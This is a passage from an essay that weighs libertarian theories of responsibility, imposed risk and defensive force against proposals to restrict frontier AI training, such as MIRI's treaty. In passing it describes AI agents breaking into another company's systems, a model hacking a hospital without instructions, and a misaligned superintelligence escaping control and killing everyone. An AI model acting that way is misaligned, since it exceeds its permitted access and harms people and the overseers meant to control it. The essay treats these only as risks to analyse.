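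Destroying the chips would take more force at first and perhaps less later. Scher and colleagues considered having governments scrap all AI chips and the factories that make them. A country that wanted to cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild the industry, which would give others plenty of time to notice. Inspectors would have much less to watch and would not have to distinguish permitted uses of a chip from forbidden ones. The team rejected this option because it would also destroy the benefits of existing AI, and because they think monitoring can work. It also would not solve the problem of better methods, since people would still have home computers.

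The team does not promise that its own version would last. It imagines leaders who suspect a secret project and must decide whether to trust the inspectors or cancel the treaty and build superintelligence first.

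## Why do libertarians say central control weakens responsibility?

According to an old libertarian argument, a treaty like MIRI's could work as planned and still leave people less responsible. If inspectors decide which training runs are safe, developers no longer have to make that judgment themselves. The argument comes mostly from Hayek's *The Constitution of Liberty* and *On Liberty* (1859) by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. Both men had ordinary trades and risks in mind, and later libertarians turned their ideas into a policy for new technology.

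### Choosing and bearing the results

Hayek held that liberty and responsibility are inseparable, because people who are free to choose must also bear the consequences. He thought we blame people to change what they do next, and he did not rest his argument on free will, which he considered a phantom problem. Someone who injures a neighbour through forgetfulness may have been unable to help it at the time, but the blame makes that person more likely to remember in future. Responsibility in this sense is a convention that teaches people to look ahead. It works without coercion and without anyone having to know what goes on in other people's minds.

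The convention needs people who make real decisions and can learn from them. Libertarians therefore have three complaints about central control, which they often run together:

- Control denies people their standing as responsible adults.
- Control makes people careless, because whatever an official has permitted comes to seem safe.
- Control moves the blame to officials, who make the decision but do not bear its cost.

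The complaint about standing is moral, and no experiment could settle it. Hayek thought the law must treat a person as either responsible or not, using the same tests for everyone, such as age. Adjusting people's freedom to an official's opinion of them reminded him of a juvenile court or a mental ward.

Hayek still accepts some state restrictions later in *The Constitution of Liberty*. He would let the state limit sales of poisons and firearms to people who meet certain standards, as long as everyone who meets them has a right to sell that courts will enforce. He also accepts general bans on a product or technique, such as a ban on phosphorus matches to protect health, if the benefits outweigh all the losses. He suspects that they rarely do, because nobody can count the inventions that a ban prevents.

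A licence for frontier training with published conditions would therefore be no more insulting to a developer than a gun dealer's licence is to the dealer. Hayek did, however, reject on principle any system in which officials decide case by case who may enter a trade or how much each firm may produce. MIRI's treaty comes close to this because medium-sized training runs would need written permission from two inspectors. To satisfy Hayek, the treaty would at least have to give developers who met the conditions a right to that permission that they could enforce in an independent court.

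### What the man on the spot knows

Hayek (1945) explained in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* why honest, careful officials can still decide badly. Much useful knowledge consists of temporary local facts, such as which ship is sailing half empty or which machine is idle. No central office can collect these facts, because they change too quickly and statistics leave out the details that matter. Instead, prices convey much of what people need to know. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economise without knowing why.

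A cap on training compute has the fault that Hayek found in statistics: it lumps together things that differ in important ways. It treats a weather model and a model for breaking into banks as equally dangerous if they took the same amount of computation to train, even though the engineers know the difference.

The argument is a weaker case for leaving developers to manage the danger themselves. Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, although someone still has to choose them, and whether a training method produces misaligned models is largely a scientific question. Developers know more about their own models than officials do, but they cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, but no price rises in the same way when a training run is dangerous. A developer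 pays the same for electricity whether the run is harmless or could kill a million strangers.

Mill wanted power spread as widely as efficiency allows and information gathered centrally as much as possible, so that each person could learn from everyone else's trials. That division suits advanced AI fairly well. Laws like California's follow it by making developers publish their safety frameworks and report incidents while leaving most decisions to them.

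### Poisons and unsafe bridges

Mill agreed that governments may act to prevent crimes and accidents before they happen. But he thought this power was much easier to abuse than the power to punish, because almost anything people do could make some crime easier. For example, the state could ban poisons if they were useful only for murder, but they also have innocent uses, so a ban would burden honest buyers.

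Mill therefore looked for milder precautions. He thought the state could require a warning label, because no buyer can want to be ignorant of the danger. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would always be expensive and would sometimes make the poison impossible to get. He preferred a register in which the seller recorded the date, the quantity, and the buyer's name, address, and stated purpose. This would take an honest customer a few minutes and give the police strong evidence against a poisoner.

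The closest equivalents for AI are publishing a model's dangerous abilities and recording who buys large numbers of chips. A libertarian who followed Mill could accept both and still oppose a cap on training. However, the poison register deters poisoners because they expect a trial. A register of chip buyers would deter someone planning a cyberattack, but not a developer who sincerely believes that a model is safe, and nobody would be left to hold a trial if the model killed everyone.

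In Mill's other example, a man is about to cross a bridge that officials know is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, they may seize him, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only possibly dangerous, they should warn him and let him decide, since only he can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. This is a strong argument for letting adults risk their own lives, but a frontier developer is more like the driver of a full coach whose passengers are asleep. Mill held people accountable for conduct that harms others, so his example does not justify letting the driver decide alone.

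Mill also wanted to keep the state small even when officials would do a job better, because people develop judgement by managing their own affairs. A government that does everything for them "dwarfs its men". He thought people used to asking permission would also blame the state for every misfortune. That seems more plausible where officials run the railways, banks and universities, as in his example, than where they inspect a few hundred data centres.

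### Permission and proof

The best-known modern version of these ideas is "permissionless innovation". Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defines it in *Permissionless Innovation* (2016) as letting people experiment with new technologies by default and dealing with problems if they develop. The opposite approach is the precautionary principle, which requires inventors to show first that they will do no harm. Thierer thinks wisdom comes from experience, including failure, so a society that forbids risky experiments cannot learn from them. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to stop an experiment.

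A passage from one of his later books, reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), compares this to treating innovators as innocent until proven guilty. The comparison is imperfect. Courts presume innocence because punishing an innocent person is a grave wrong, and they can wait for proof because the crime is already over. Delaying a safe model is a much smaller wrong to its maker, and proof that a model is dangerous may come only after it has done damage.

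Thierer accepts some limits, such as those on owning uranium and bazookas, and thinks precaution may make sense when harm is highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. If a superintelligence killed everyone, the harm would be physical, irreversible and catastrophic. People disagree about whether this is probable and how soon it could happen. Thierer and Yudkowsky differ more on those two questions than on whether such a threat could justify precaution.

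His demand for high probability fits poorly with his own examples, though. Most people who owned a bazooka would never fire it at anyone, and governments restrict bazookas because the few exceptions would be so destructive. By the same reasoning, a 1% chance of killing eight billion people would justify a great deal of precaution, since it equals 80 million deaths on average. The usual reply is that someone can always imagine a disaster large enough to justify any precaution. In *Rules for Robots*, James Broughel warns against this trap, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. The warning is fair when the chance is one in a trillion, but it hardly applies to a chance as high as 1%.

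*The Proactionary Principle* (2005) offers a more formal alternative to precaution. Breakthrough Institute's *The Proactionary Principle* attributes the principle to the philosopher Max More, a founder of transhumanism, the movement for improving human beings through technology. The principle also puts the burden of proof on people who propose restrictions. Under it, decision-makers should count the benefits that would be lost to a restriction, deal with known dangers before hypothetical ones, and treat natural risks as seriously as man-made ones. Restrictions are acceptable only if a harm is both serious and reasonably likely, and they must be reviewed later.

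Libertarians argue that people learn "by acting", so forbidding action stunts their capacity for rational decisions. In a later article, More (2006) accuses the precautionary principle of assuming that people can work everything out by thought alone. *The Proactionary Principle* also charges that activists who stop a technology take no responsibility for the results. Its example is a campaign against pesticides that overlooked the possibility that restricting them would raise cancer rates.

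Both principles rely heavily on the judgment of the person applying them. *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), published on Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes regulating technology, admits that neither side has an agreed definition of technological harm. Without one, "innovation allowed unless it does serious harm" and "innovation forbidden unless it is safe" can produce the same decision.

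### What libertarians now write about AI

Thierer applied his approach to AI in 2023, when an open letter called for developers to pause for six months. He rejected the pause and, on the Technology Liberation Front, called Yudkowsky's proposal for airstrikes "quite insane". *Stop the AI Pause* (2023), an AEI essay he wrote with two colleagues, recommended that governments rely on existing law and create new tools in response to actual rather than anticipated problems.

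Libertarians have largely kept this position as models have improved. In January 2026, Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026) called the plan in Yudkowsky's book an extreme proposal to outlaw promising progress. Senator Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence that September, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Reason's editor, Katherine Mangu-Ward (2026), had already singled him out in *No One Can Control the Future* as someone who certainly could not control the future. At the Cato Institute, Juan Londono warns against rigid rules that could smother AI before people understand its benefits, and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *The AI Future*, recommends step-by-step governance that respects rights.

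Much of this writing is about lost progress, but Hayek and Mill worried at least as much about damage to people's character. The Cato Institute's *Something Big Is Happening in AI* is closer to their view. It recommends "adaptation and individual action" instead of the protective measures of the COVID pandemic, and expresses confidence that Americans are adaptable and driven. Individual action is a reasonable response to a changing job market, but it does little to protect someone who could die because of a training run in another country.

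Jack Nicastro (2026), a Reason journalist, observes that Democrats' bills in Congress tend to target individual misconduct, such as making deepfakes, while Republicans' bills tend to regulate the models themselves. The libertarian argument about responsibility applies to laws on models, because they restrain developers before anyone has misused anything. Laws against misuse leave people free and hold them responsible for what they do.

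People can prefer to wait and still think AI is dangerous. Dean Ball told the interviewer Wiblin that superintelligence would probably arrive within 20 years and that AI-assisted bioweapons were a real threat. He still thinks a democratic government is meant to react to the public's impulses. Broughel praises companies' incentives to fix their own problems, but concedes that existential risks will probably need special and potentially more aggressive solutions. Some on the American right oppose waiting. Joel Thayer, in *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous*, calls doing nothing "a very risky gamble" and compares it with the earlier failure to act on social media.

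### Do safety rules make people careless?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths. He thought that drivers who felt safer drove more recklessly, and that the extra deaths among pedestrians and others cancelled out the lives saved inside cars. Later evidence has given this theory much less support. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared seat belt use across American states over time. They found that belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had claimed, and found no significant evidence that belts encouraged careless driving.

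Research on medicine bottles, a modern version of Mill's example, has had similar results. Kip Viscusi (1984) found no clear benefit from child-resistant caps on aspirin and suspected that they lulled parents into leaving bottles within reach. But Gregory Rodgers (1996) estimated that similar packaging for prescription drugs had prevented about 460 deaths among young children in the United States between 1974 and 1992. Some parents probably became less careful, but the caps still saved children's lives.

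Penalties can weaken moral motives in another way. In an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), six day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Late collections roughly doubled, and did not fall when the fines ended. Apparently, parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, but the fine made them feel they were paying for a service. A developer could treat California's maximum fine of $1 million the same way. This is a reason to avoid small fines for serious violations, and perhaps to prefer penalties that nobody would mistake for a price.

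The history of flying may be a better guide to large companies than the behaviour of parents and drivers. Thierer points out in Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* that strict precaution would have banned the first aeroplanes, and says only trial and error made them safer. Airlines did learn from crashes, but American aviation companies asked for federal regulation in the 1920s, partly because the public was afraid to fly. Investigators have since published the causes of crashes, and regulators have made every airline adopt the remedies. Pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA. Flying became very safe under some of the strictest rules in any industry, which is hard to explain if rules generally make people careless.

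The Boeing 737 MAX shows how official approval can create false confidence. The American regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, and Boeing staff misled it about a flight control system. Faults involving that system led to two crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Airlines and pilots had trusted the certificate. Government approval of an AI model could similarly lead hospitals and banks to stop testing it themselves. On this evidence, the libertarian worry is most convincing when applied to a regulated company's customers, who may stop checking for themselves. It is less convincing as a prediction that the company will become careless, and it gives little reason to expect that a rule will do more harm than good.

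### Who takes the blame?

Government permission can protect a company from blame. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court decided that federal approval of a high-risk medical device bars most lawsuits under state law over its safety. Yet a year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court let a patient who had lost part of an arm sue a drug maker, although the regulator had approved the drug's label. The statute on drugs, unlike the one on devices, did not restrict such claims. Legislators can therefore keep AI companies responsible by writing into an AI law that a licence is no defence.

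It is harder to make officials suffer the consequences of their own mistakes. When a regulator approves a drug that kills people, the victims' families know whom to blame, but patients who die while the regulator delays a good drug for two years may never hear of it. *The Proactionary Principle* similarly compares precaution to a court injunction for which nobody is liable if it does harm. Because delay draws less blame, officials have a reason to be too cautious, and they would probably hold up many useful AI products. An advocate of limits would still prefer too much caution to too little for the few models that might endanger everyone.

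Developers don't bear the full consequences of their mistakes either. If a company's model kills a million strangers, the company can lose no more than it owns. Hayek's warning that "everybody's responsibility is nobody's responsibility" applies well to a race between ten developers, since each can say that another would have built the model anyway. A single authority with the power to refuse permission might make it clearer whom to blame, but a council on which two rival powers each had a veto would make it unclear again.

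### When nobody can learn afterwards

Hayek thought people should answer only for effects they could foresee and reasonably take into account in ordinary circumstances, and that holding people responsible does not work if they cannot learn from experience. He also thought people cannot feel for millions of strangers as they do for their neighbours. As Halina Šimo reads him, being responsible towards strangers means managing one's own sphere of freedom well and letting others do the same.

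These conditions hold poorly for a developer of superintelligence. Experts disagree about what the model would do, nearly all the people at risk are strangers to the developer, and the harm would extend beyond the developer's sphere. If the worst happened, nobody would be left to learn from it. Under Hayek's theory, responsibility as he understood it would give such a developer very little guidance, and the theory does not imply that the developer should be free to go ahead.

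The theory works much better for smaller failures. J. Britt Holbrook and Briggle discuss the engineers who first injected high-pressure fluid into oil wells in the 1940s. The engineers did not know which technique would work best, but earlier results suggested the experiment was worth the risk, and others refined the method over millions of treatments. AI developers have learned this way too. OpenAI tightened its monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, a serious failure that everybody survived. Like Ostrom's villagers, developers can keep learning this way only if people survive the first really bad failure.

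### Hans Jonas and the unborn

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas based his ethics on the cases that Hayek left out. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that traditional ethics dealt mainly with people who lived near one another at the same time, but modern technology can harm people who do not exist yet and so cannot object, sue or take revenge. His model of responsibility was a parent's care for a newborn child, who has done nothing to earn that care and cannot return it. In his view, the duty comes from having power over someone vulnerable, whether or not anyone will hold the powerful person to account.

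Jonas concluded from this that people may risk their own lives and, to some extent, other people's interests, but nobody may stake the existence of humanity, however good the prize. He thought a statesman may gamble with a nation's survival to avert something terrible, but not to turn a tolerable future into a splendid one. Under this rule, curing every disease would not justify building a superintelligence that might kill everyone. When predictions about a powerful technology conflict, Jonas wanted the gloomy ones to count for more. Even Thierer finds caution easier to defend when a technology could change what it means to be human, as with cloning.

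Jonas doubted that democracies would make the necessary sacrifices, because future generations cannot vote. He considered whether an autocracy might do better, since it can impose unpopular measures without consent, and wondered whether a well-meaning elite might have to deceive the public about its reasons. He had fled Nazi Germany and did not present any of this as an ideal, but the historian Richard Wolin later criticised the authoritarian side of his thought. The German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel objected that a parent's care for a child is a poor model for politics among adults, who should settle their shared responsibilities by discussion. The Soviet record also gives little reason to expect an autocracy to look after the future. Soviet planners diverted so much river water to grow cotton that most of the Aral Sea dried up.

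Jonas's preference for gloomy predictions also has a problem, because inaction can be catastrophic too. Thierer quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein as saying that it makes no sense to avert one catastrophe by steps that create the risk of another. If a future plague could kill everyone and only advanced AI could stop it, fear would be a reason both to build the AI and to ban it, so someone would still have to estimate which danger was greater.

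Responsibility for the unborn doesn't have to mean rule by an elite, however. Since 1994, the German constitution has required the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations. In 2021, the constitutional court struck down part of a climate law because it left too much of the reduction in emissions until after 2030. The judges reasoned that young people would then face such drastic cuts that they would lose much of their freedom. Parliament tightened the law within months.

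## When may force be used against people who impose risks?

Libertarians accept force against people who violate rights. Whether they can accept force against an AI developer who has harmed nobody yet depends on whether endangering people itself violates their rights.

Libertarians need a rule that allows driving but forbids playing Russian roulette with a stranger's life, and they have been looking for one since at least the 1970s. The two simplest rules have absurd results. If people have a right against every risk they did not agree to, nobody may drive, because any driver might hit a pedestrian. If they have a right only against actual harm, someone may load one bullet into a revolver, spin the cylinder, aim at a stranger and pull the trigger, and nobody may interfere until the gun fires.

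### Adding up small risks

One difference between driving and roulette is the size of the risk. Saner (1982), in *Imposed Risk Controversies*, tried to set numerical limits on the risks people may impose on others. He thought everyone wants both to stay alive and to go about their business without constant interference, and he based his limits on these two wishes. He argued that a one in 1,000 lifetime chance that other people's activities will seriously injure you is too high, while a one in 100,000 chance is too small to complain about. He converted these figures into rough yearly limits. The last column below, which is not part of his test, shows how many deaths to expect each year if all eight billion people in the world faced the same risk of dying.

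| Yearly risk to one person | Over 75 years | Saner's verdict | Expected deaths worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 or more | 1 in 1,300 | The person may have it stopped | 80,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 13,000 | The two sides should compromise | 8,000 |
| 1 in 10 million or less | 1 in 130,000 | No remedy | 800 |

Suppose a training run gives everyone alive a one-in-a-million chance of dying. That is about the risk of driving a couple of hundred miles, and few people would go to court over it. Across 8 billion people, though, it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Saner's limits would let a man stop his neighbour from imposing a one-in-100,000 risk on him alone, but would give nobody a remedy against a one-in-ten-million risk to the whole world, even though the second risk causes 80 million times as many expected deaths.

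A libertarian can reply that rights belong to individuals and that no individual suffers 8,000 deaths. Each person has a trivial complaint, and trivial complaints do not add up to a serious one. This is consistent, but it would let a company do something practically certain to kill thousands of people, as long as nobody knew which ones. If the risks to different people are independent, the number of deaths will almost certainly be between 7,700 and 8,300.

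A superintelligence would be more likely to kill everyone or no one than to kill only some people. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone and otherwise kills no one, the expected number of deaths is still 8,000 and each person still faces a one-in-a-million risk. The two cases are therefore equivalent under a theory based only on risks to individuals. But if everyone died, there would be no later generations.

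Published estimates of the danger from AI are much higher than one in a million. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, forecasters with strong track records gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and AI specialists gave 3%. Spread evenly over 78 years, 0.38% is about one in 20,000 a year, five times the level at which Saner would let people stop an activity. But if ten developers contribute equally, each imposes a risk of only about one in 200,000 a year, and Saner would tell them to compromise. On the specialists' figure, each of the ten would exceed the limit alone. These estimates are old and the exact numbers are unreliable, but the calculation shows that when a limit applies to each activity separately, several activities can stay under it while their combined risk exceeds it.

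### Nozick's unfinished answer

Robert Nozick recognized this difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Many acts that frighten nobody can together create a serious danger, but banning them all would be too strict, so somebody has to choose which to allow. A society might permit trains and forbid Russian roulette because only the trains are valuable, even if the gun had so many chambers that the game was no more dangerous than the trains. But Nozick could find nobody with the right to make that choice in a world without a state.

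Nozick discussed risk while arguing that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights. He imagined private protection agencies whose clients live among people who prefer to punish wrongdoers themselves and might punish the wrong person. "Must one wait to act until afterwards?" he asked. He thought some probability of wrongful punishment, short of certainty, must be enough to let an agency step in to protect its client.

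Nozick pictured a person's rights as a boundary, and asked why we should ever forbid people to cross it if they fully compensate the person afterwards. By "forbid" he meant punishing the act as well as requiring compensation. One reason to punish is that offenders sometimes escape. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, *G* the gain and *C* the total loss to an offender who gets caught, then the threat of that loss will probably not deter anyone when *pC* is less than (1 − *p*)*G*. With a one in ten chance of getting caught, the loss has to be more than nine times the gain. If a developer's model killed everyone, nobody would be left to catch the developer, so *p* would be zero.

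A more original reason is fear. Someone who hears that a neighbour broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the neighbour lucky. But if a stranger says, "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I'll pay you $2,000," the same person will spend the month afraid. People who are never attacked also suffer this fear, and no attacker compensates them for it. Nozick concluded that the public has a legitimate interest in forbidding acts that people would fear even if they knew they would be fully compensated. This reason doesn't apply to acts that people wouldn't fear if they expected compensation, such as someone borrowing their car.

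Death by superintelligence seems to be a clear case of such an act, but fear is a poor guide to which AI projects are dangerous. Nobody fears a secret training run, however dangerous it is, and many people fear vaccines that are very safe. Nozick held that fear alone does not justify a ban, because the feared act must also cross someone's boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* also raises the question of whether there is any right against fear.

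Nozick also explained why we should not forbid every crossing without consent. People cause accidents with the best intentions, and sometimes nobody can identify or reach the people affected in advance. When an act might cross a boundary but probably won't, he saw three possibilities:

1. Forbid the act and punish it, even if it turns out to harm nobody.
2. Allow it if the person responsible compensates anyone who is actually harmed.
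3. Allow it if the person responsible compensates everyone exposed to the risk, harmed or not.

The second option is useless if the victims are dead and the company could not have paid. The third, which some people now propose for AI in the form of insurance, would mean paying nearly everyone on Earth. That leaves a ban, at least for the largest risks, but Nozick did not say how large a risk has to be. He considered setting a level of expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, above which an act violates rights. But in the natural-rights tradition, even stealing a penny violates rights. If we set the level at one penny and value a life at $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone reaches that level, and a driver may well exceed it by passing a cyclist on a narrow road. Nozick found it difficult to imagine a principled way to set the level, and admitted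 that nobody had yet produced a satisfactory alternative.

Even so, some of Nozick's examples point fairly clearly towards allowing limits on AI. He thought that people who ban an epileptic from driving to protect themselves must compensate him, perhaps by paying for taxis, because driving is a normal part of life and he might never have hurt anyone. But he thought people could stop a manufacturer from using a very risky process near their homes without compensating him, since he can still make his living in safer ways. A frontier developer with existing models to sell is in much the same position as the manufacturer. A researcher who has spent twenty years on a topic that MIRI's treaty would outlaw is closer to the epileptic, and Nozick's principle might require the countries that signed the treaty to compensate the researcher.

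Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, called Nozick's solution to the problem of risky acts "radically mistaken". Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, finds that the attempt fails at every step, and that Nozick treated natural rights as restricted rather than absolute without saying so. If Warren is right, a libertarian who believes in absolute rights cannot use Nozick's conclusions about the manufacturer without giving up some of that absolutism.

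### Waiting for the overt act

In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, Murray Rothbard (1982) set a fixed threshold for using force. He allowed it only against someone who physically invades another person's body or property, or who commits an overt act that threatens to do so immediately. Under this rule, you may not use force against a man who frowns at you across the street, however sincerely you fear him, but you may shoot first if he pulls out a gun and points it at you.

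Rothbard can therefore condemn Russian roulette before the gun fires, because aiming at someone is an overt act. He quoted the libertarian lawyer Randy Barnett, who required "something more than mere preparation" and thought risk alone wasn't enough. AI developers don't aim at anyone, and under this rule, training a model that might later escape would count as preparation at most.

Rothbard's main reason was that the people we fear have rights too. A law that lets you strike earlier makes you safer from attackers, but less safe from frightened people who mistake you for one. In an American case from 1896, a storekeeper facing a riot shot a plain-clothes policeman who had come to help him. Rothbard thought the storekeeper should have to pay even if his mistake was reasonable, because the policeman had not attacked him and could rightly have shot back. This is a good argument against letting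 anyone who is afraid of AI attack a data centre. Rothbard went further and claimed that no law can reduce risk overall, because risk is subjective and nobody can add it up across people. That is hard to believe, since laws against drunk driving surely prevent many more deaths than they cause.

If it is unclear whether someone is an aggressor, Rothbard would have the courts do nothing. He would require the accuser to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that this defendant caused this injury, as plainly as "A hit B". Statistics would not be enough, so he would not accept the higher rate of lung cancer among smokers as proof that smoking caused a particular case, because many smokers never get the disease. In another passage from the same article, quoted by the Mises Institute, he permits coercion only against a proven aggressor, which leads him to reject regulation as well.

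Nobody could meet this standard before an AI catastrophe, and it would be hard to meet even after a smaller disaster. Rothbard denied that employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit without orders, and he thought that only individuals act, not corporations. Suppose a thousand engineers trained a model that then broke into a hospital's computers without anyone's instructions, and patients died. A court might find no individual who had attacked them. So Rothbard's theory rules out limits on training and also weakens the lawsuits that other libertarians would use instead.

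His insistence on physical invasion helps distinguish the danger of AI from ordinary competition. A company that ruins its rival by selling a better razor blade violates no right, and in his view the same would be true of a model that took someone's job. Nozick was less careful because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, his principle covers acts that "might harm" others, not only acts that might violate their rights. Read literally, the principle could let people stop AI from replacing them if they compensated its makers.

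Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, argued that theories of natural rights in the tradition of John Locke are too strict about pollution and may be too lax about risks that never end in damage. Smoke drifts onto other people's property without their permission, so a consistent follower of Locke would have to shut down a great deal of ordinary activity. Railton thinks the laxness about risk should especially trouble people who base rights on respect for persons. Someone who plays Russian roulette with a stranger's life fails to respect that person, even if the gun doesn't fire. Railton examined several ways of repairing the theory and found that they mostly caused new problems.

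This is a strong objection to the claim that rights alone determine which risks to forbid. Libertarians still need not tolerate every risk until it causes damage. They could let a legislature or a court set the limit, as they do with speed limits, and then treat a breach as a violation. But that is a large concession. *The Poverty of Natural Rights Libertarianism* argues that natural rights leave much of a society's law undecided, and so leave room for a much larger state than most libertarians want.

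### The eleventh shooter

Jason Brennan argued in 2016 that even libertarians should accept compulsory vaccination. Like the ten developers, people who refuse vaccines collectively endanger others, although one more refusal usually makes no difference.

Brennan imagined ten marksmen about to shoot an innocent child. Their bullets will all arrive at the same moment, and any one of them would be fatal. They invite you to fire an eleventh shot. The child will die whatever you do, yet it seems wrong to join in, and permissible for someone to stop you by force. Brennan explained this by a "clean hands principle", a duty not to take part in activities by which a group harms people or exposes them to unacceptable risk, which others may sometimes enforce. He borrowed his test of acceptable risk from the philosopher Sven Hansson, who allows a risk if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that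 benefits the person exposed. Ordinary driving passes this test because nearly everyone gains from a rule that permits it, but leaving a bomb in the street with a one in 10,000 chance of exploding fails.

*Libertarianism and Collective Action* (2018) objects that the marksmen are a misleading example because each shot is enough to kill the child. A libertarian can therefore condemn each marksman individually, without any principle about groups. One person's decision to skip a vaccine, by contrast, is neither necessary nor sufficient for an outbreak. The article suggests that it is more like sending a website a piece of code that is harmless alone but endangers the site if enough people do the same. Libertarians could accept force in that case, but only as the number of senders approaches the dangerous level, and they would have to stop using it once the number had fallen again.

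Bernstein (2017), in *The case against libertarian arguments for compulsory vaccination*, is more sceptical and holds that such arguments either fail or prove too much. A similar argument about AI can easily prove too much. A customer who pays $20 a month for a chatbot helps to finance the next training run, so if contributing to a collective risk is enough to justify force, the state could use force against millions of subscribers.

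Under Brennan's argument, a developer who says that a rival would build the same model anyway is in the position of the eleventh marksman, and the near certainty of the outcome does not make it right to join in. But libertarians may not need the principle to justify force against the most advanced developers. If one training run could produce a superintelligence that killed everyone, that run would be sufficient for the harm. The developer would resemble someone with a deadly infection who insists on going to work, and many libertarians accept quarantine. Most researchers, chip makers and investors are more like the unvaccinated. Whether force against them was justified would depend on how close the whole industry was to the danger level. Nobody knows that level for AI, although doctors can estimate the equivalent for measles.

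A limit on training is also less intrusive than a compulsory vaccine, because it forbids an activity and puts nothing into anyone's body. But the comparison favours the developers in two ways. First, Brennan assumed strong and easily available evidence that the vaccines are safe and effective, so that people who reject them are being unreasonable. Experts on AI still disagree about the danger, so a developer who disagrees with Yudkowsky is not unreasonable in the way that a parent who takes medical advice from a celebrity is. Second, refusing a vaccine does not benefit other people, whereas AI might cure their diseases. Developers can therefore claim that their work passes Hansson's test, as driving does.

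Brennan mentioned a simpler argument but did not rely on it. Most libertarians think rights give way when respecting them would bring disaster. For example, they would let you steal a car to stop a madman with a nuclear bomb. Brennan doubted that recent outbreaks of measles and whooping cough were bad enough to count as disasters. Human extinction obviously would be, so this argument suits AI much better than vaccines, provided the danger is real.

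### Self-defence before the attack

How sure people must be before they defend themselves depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. A court that demands 99% certainty is treating a wrongful conviction as 99 times worse than a wrongful acquittal. With AI, the gap between the two mistakes is far larger, and failing to act is the worse one. Suppose stopping a training run would delay medicines that could have saved 100,000 people, while the run has some chance of killing eight billion. Counting only lives, stopping it is worthwhile if that chance is above 100,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000, or one in 80,000. If the delay would lead to ten million deaths, the threshold rises to one in 800.

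A libertarian need not accept a sum like this, since the same reasoning would also justify many rights violations unrelated to AI. But even Nozick allowed defensive force without certainty of harm. He let the permitted force increase with the expected harm, and he allowed some force against an attacker who was not responsible for the threat, such as a psychotic one, though less than against a responsible attacker. A developer's good intentions would therefore reduce the force that others may use, but not rule it out. Nozick also limited force to what is necessary to repel the attack.

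The requirement that defensive force be necessary rules out most private violence. If Yudkowsky is right that attacks on developers don't work, the attackers cannot claim to be defending anyone, because force with no prospect of averting a threat isn't defence.

Lawyers usually require a threat to be imminent as well. In 1841, the American secretary of state Daniel Webster wrote that a country acting in self-defence must show a need that leaves "no moment for deliberation". When Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The rule is usually meant to make people try everything else while there is still time, but it does this badly if the last chance to act comes long before the harm. Soldiers might be unable to stop a misaligned superintelligence once it existed, so the last chance could come before training began. An imminence rule would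 then forbid force until it was too late for force to work. It seems better to ask whether waiting would destroy the chance to prevent the harm, although a government could abuse that test by always claiming that this was its last chance to act.

Weaker evidence can still justify milder measures. Saner describes a newcomer who buys a farm above a region's supply of drinking water. Trucks regularly deliver drums marked "toxic", guard dogs patrol the fence, and the owner politely refuses to explain. The drums may be empty or safely stored, so it isn't clear that the danger is immediate, but Saner suggests the neighbours might reasonably demand an explanation. Likewise, people at risk from AI could demand to see a developer's safety tests even if the evidence of danger were too weak to justify closing its data centre. In a borderline case, such as a company that stores explosives near an office,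 Saner would have the two sides share the cost of a cheap safeguard.

Saner relied on independent engineers and insurance appraisers to estimate such risks, and they can draw on records of earthquakes and fires. No comparable records exist for superintelligence. If each developer acts on its own estimate, the one most confident that its system is safe decides for everybody. Letting anyone who is frightened intervene leaves the decision to the most fearful person, and would allow Rothbard's storekeeper to shoot. A common judge avoids both problems but still needs a rule for when experts disagree. Suppose half of them put the chance that a run kills everyone at 10% and the other half at zero. A court that required proof beyond a reasonable doubt would let the run go ahead, while one that averaged the estimates would find a 5% chance and stop it.

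Nozick's account of protection agencies may offer a way to avoid choosing between the experts. He thought a client might announce that nobody may punish him without first establishing his guilt by a suitable procedure, and that an agency could then penalize anyone who skipped the procedure, even if the client was guilty. People at risk from AI could insist that developers use an agreed method to show that a model is safe before training it. A developer who refused would be at fault for refusing, even if the model would have been harmless. However, this reverses the presumption of innocence that Rothbard and Thierer defend, and it requires a method that can detect a dangerous model. Without one, the demand would amount to a ban.

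### Would the people at risk agree?

Most libertarians think it is permissible to impose a risk on people who consent to it. Nozick thought people may let others do anything to them, unless they have promised a third party otherwise. A developer's employees and customers have arguably accepted some of the danger, but nearly everyone else has not. Asking them would not help, because a single refusal would block the project. Even if each of eight billion people had a one in a billion chance of refusing, we should expect eight refusals, and the chance of getting none would be about 0.03%.

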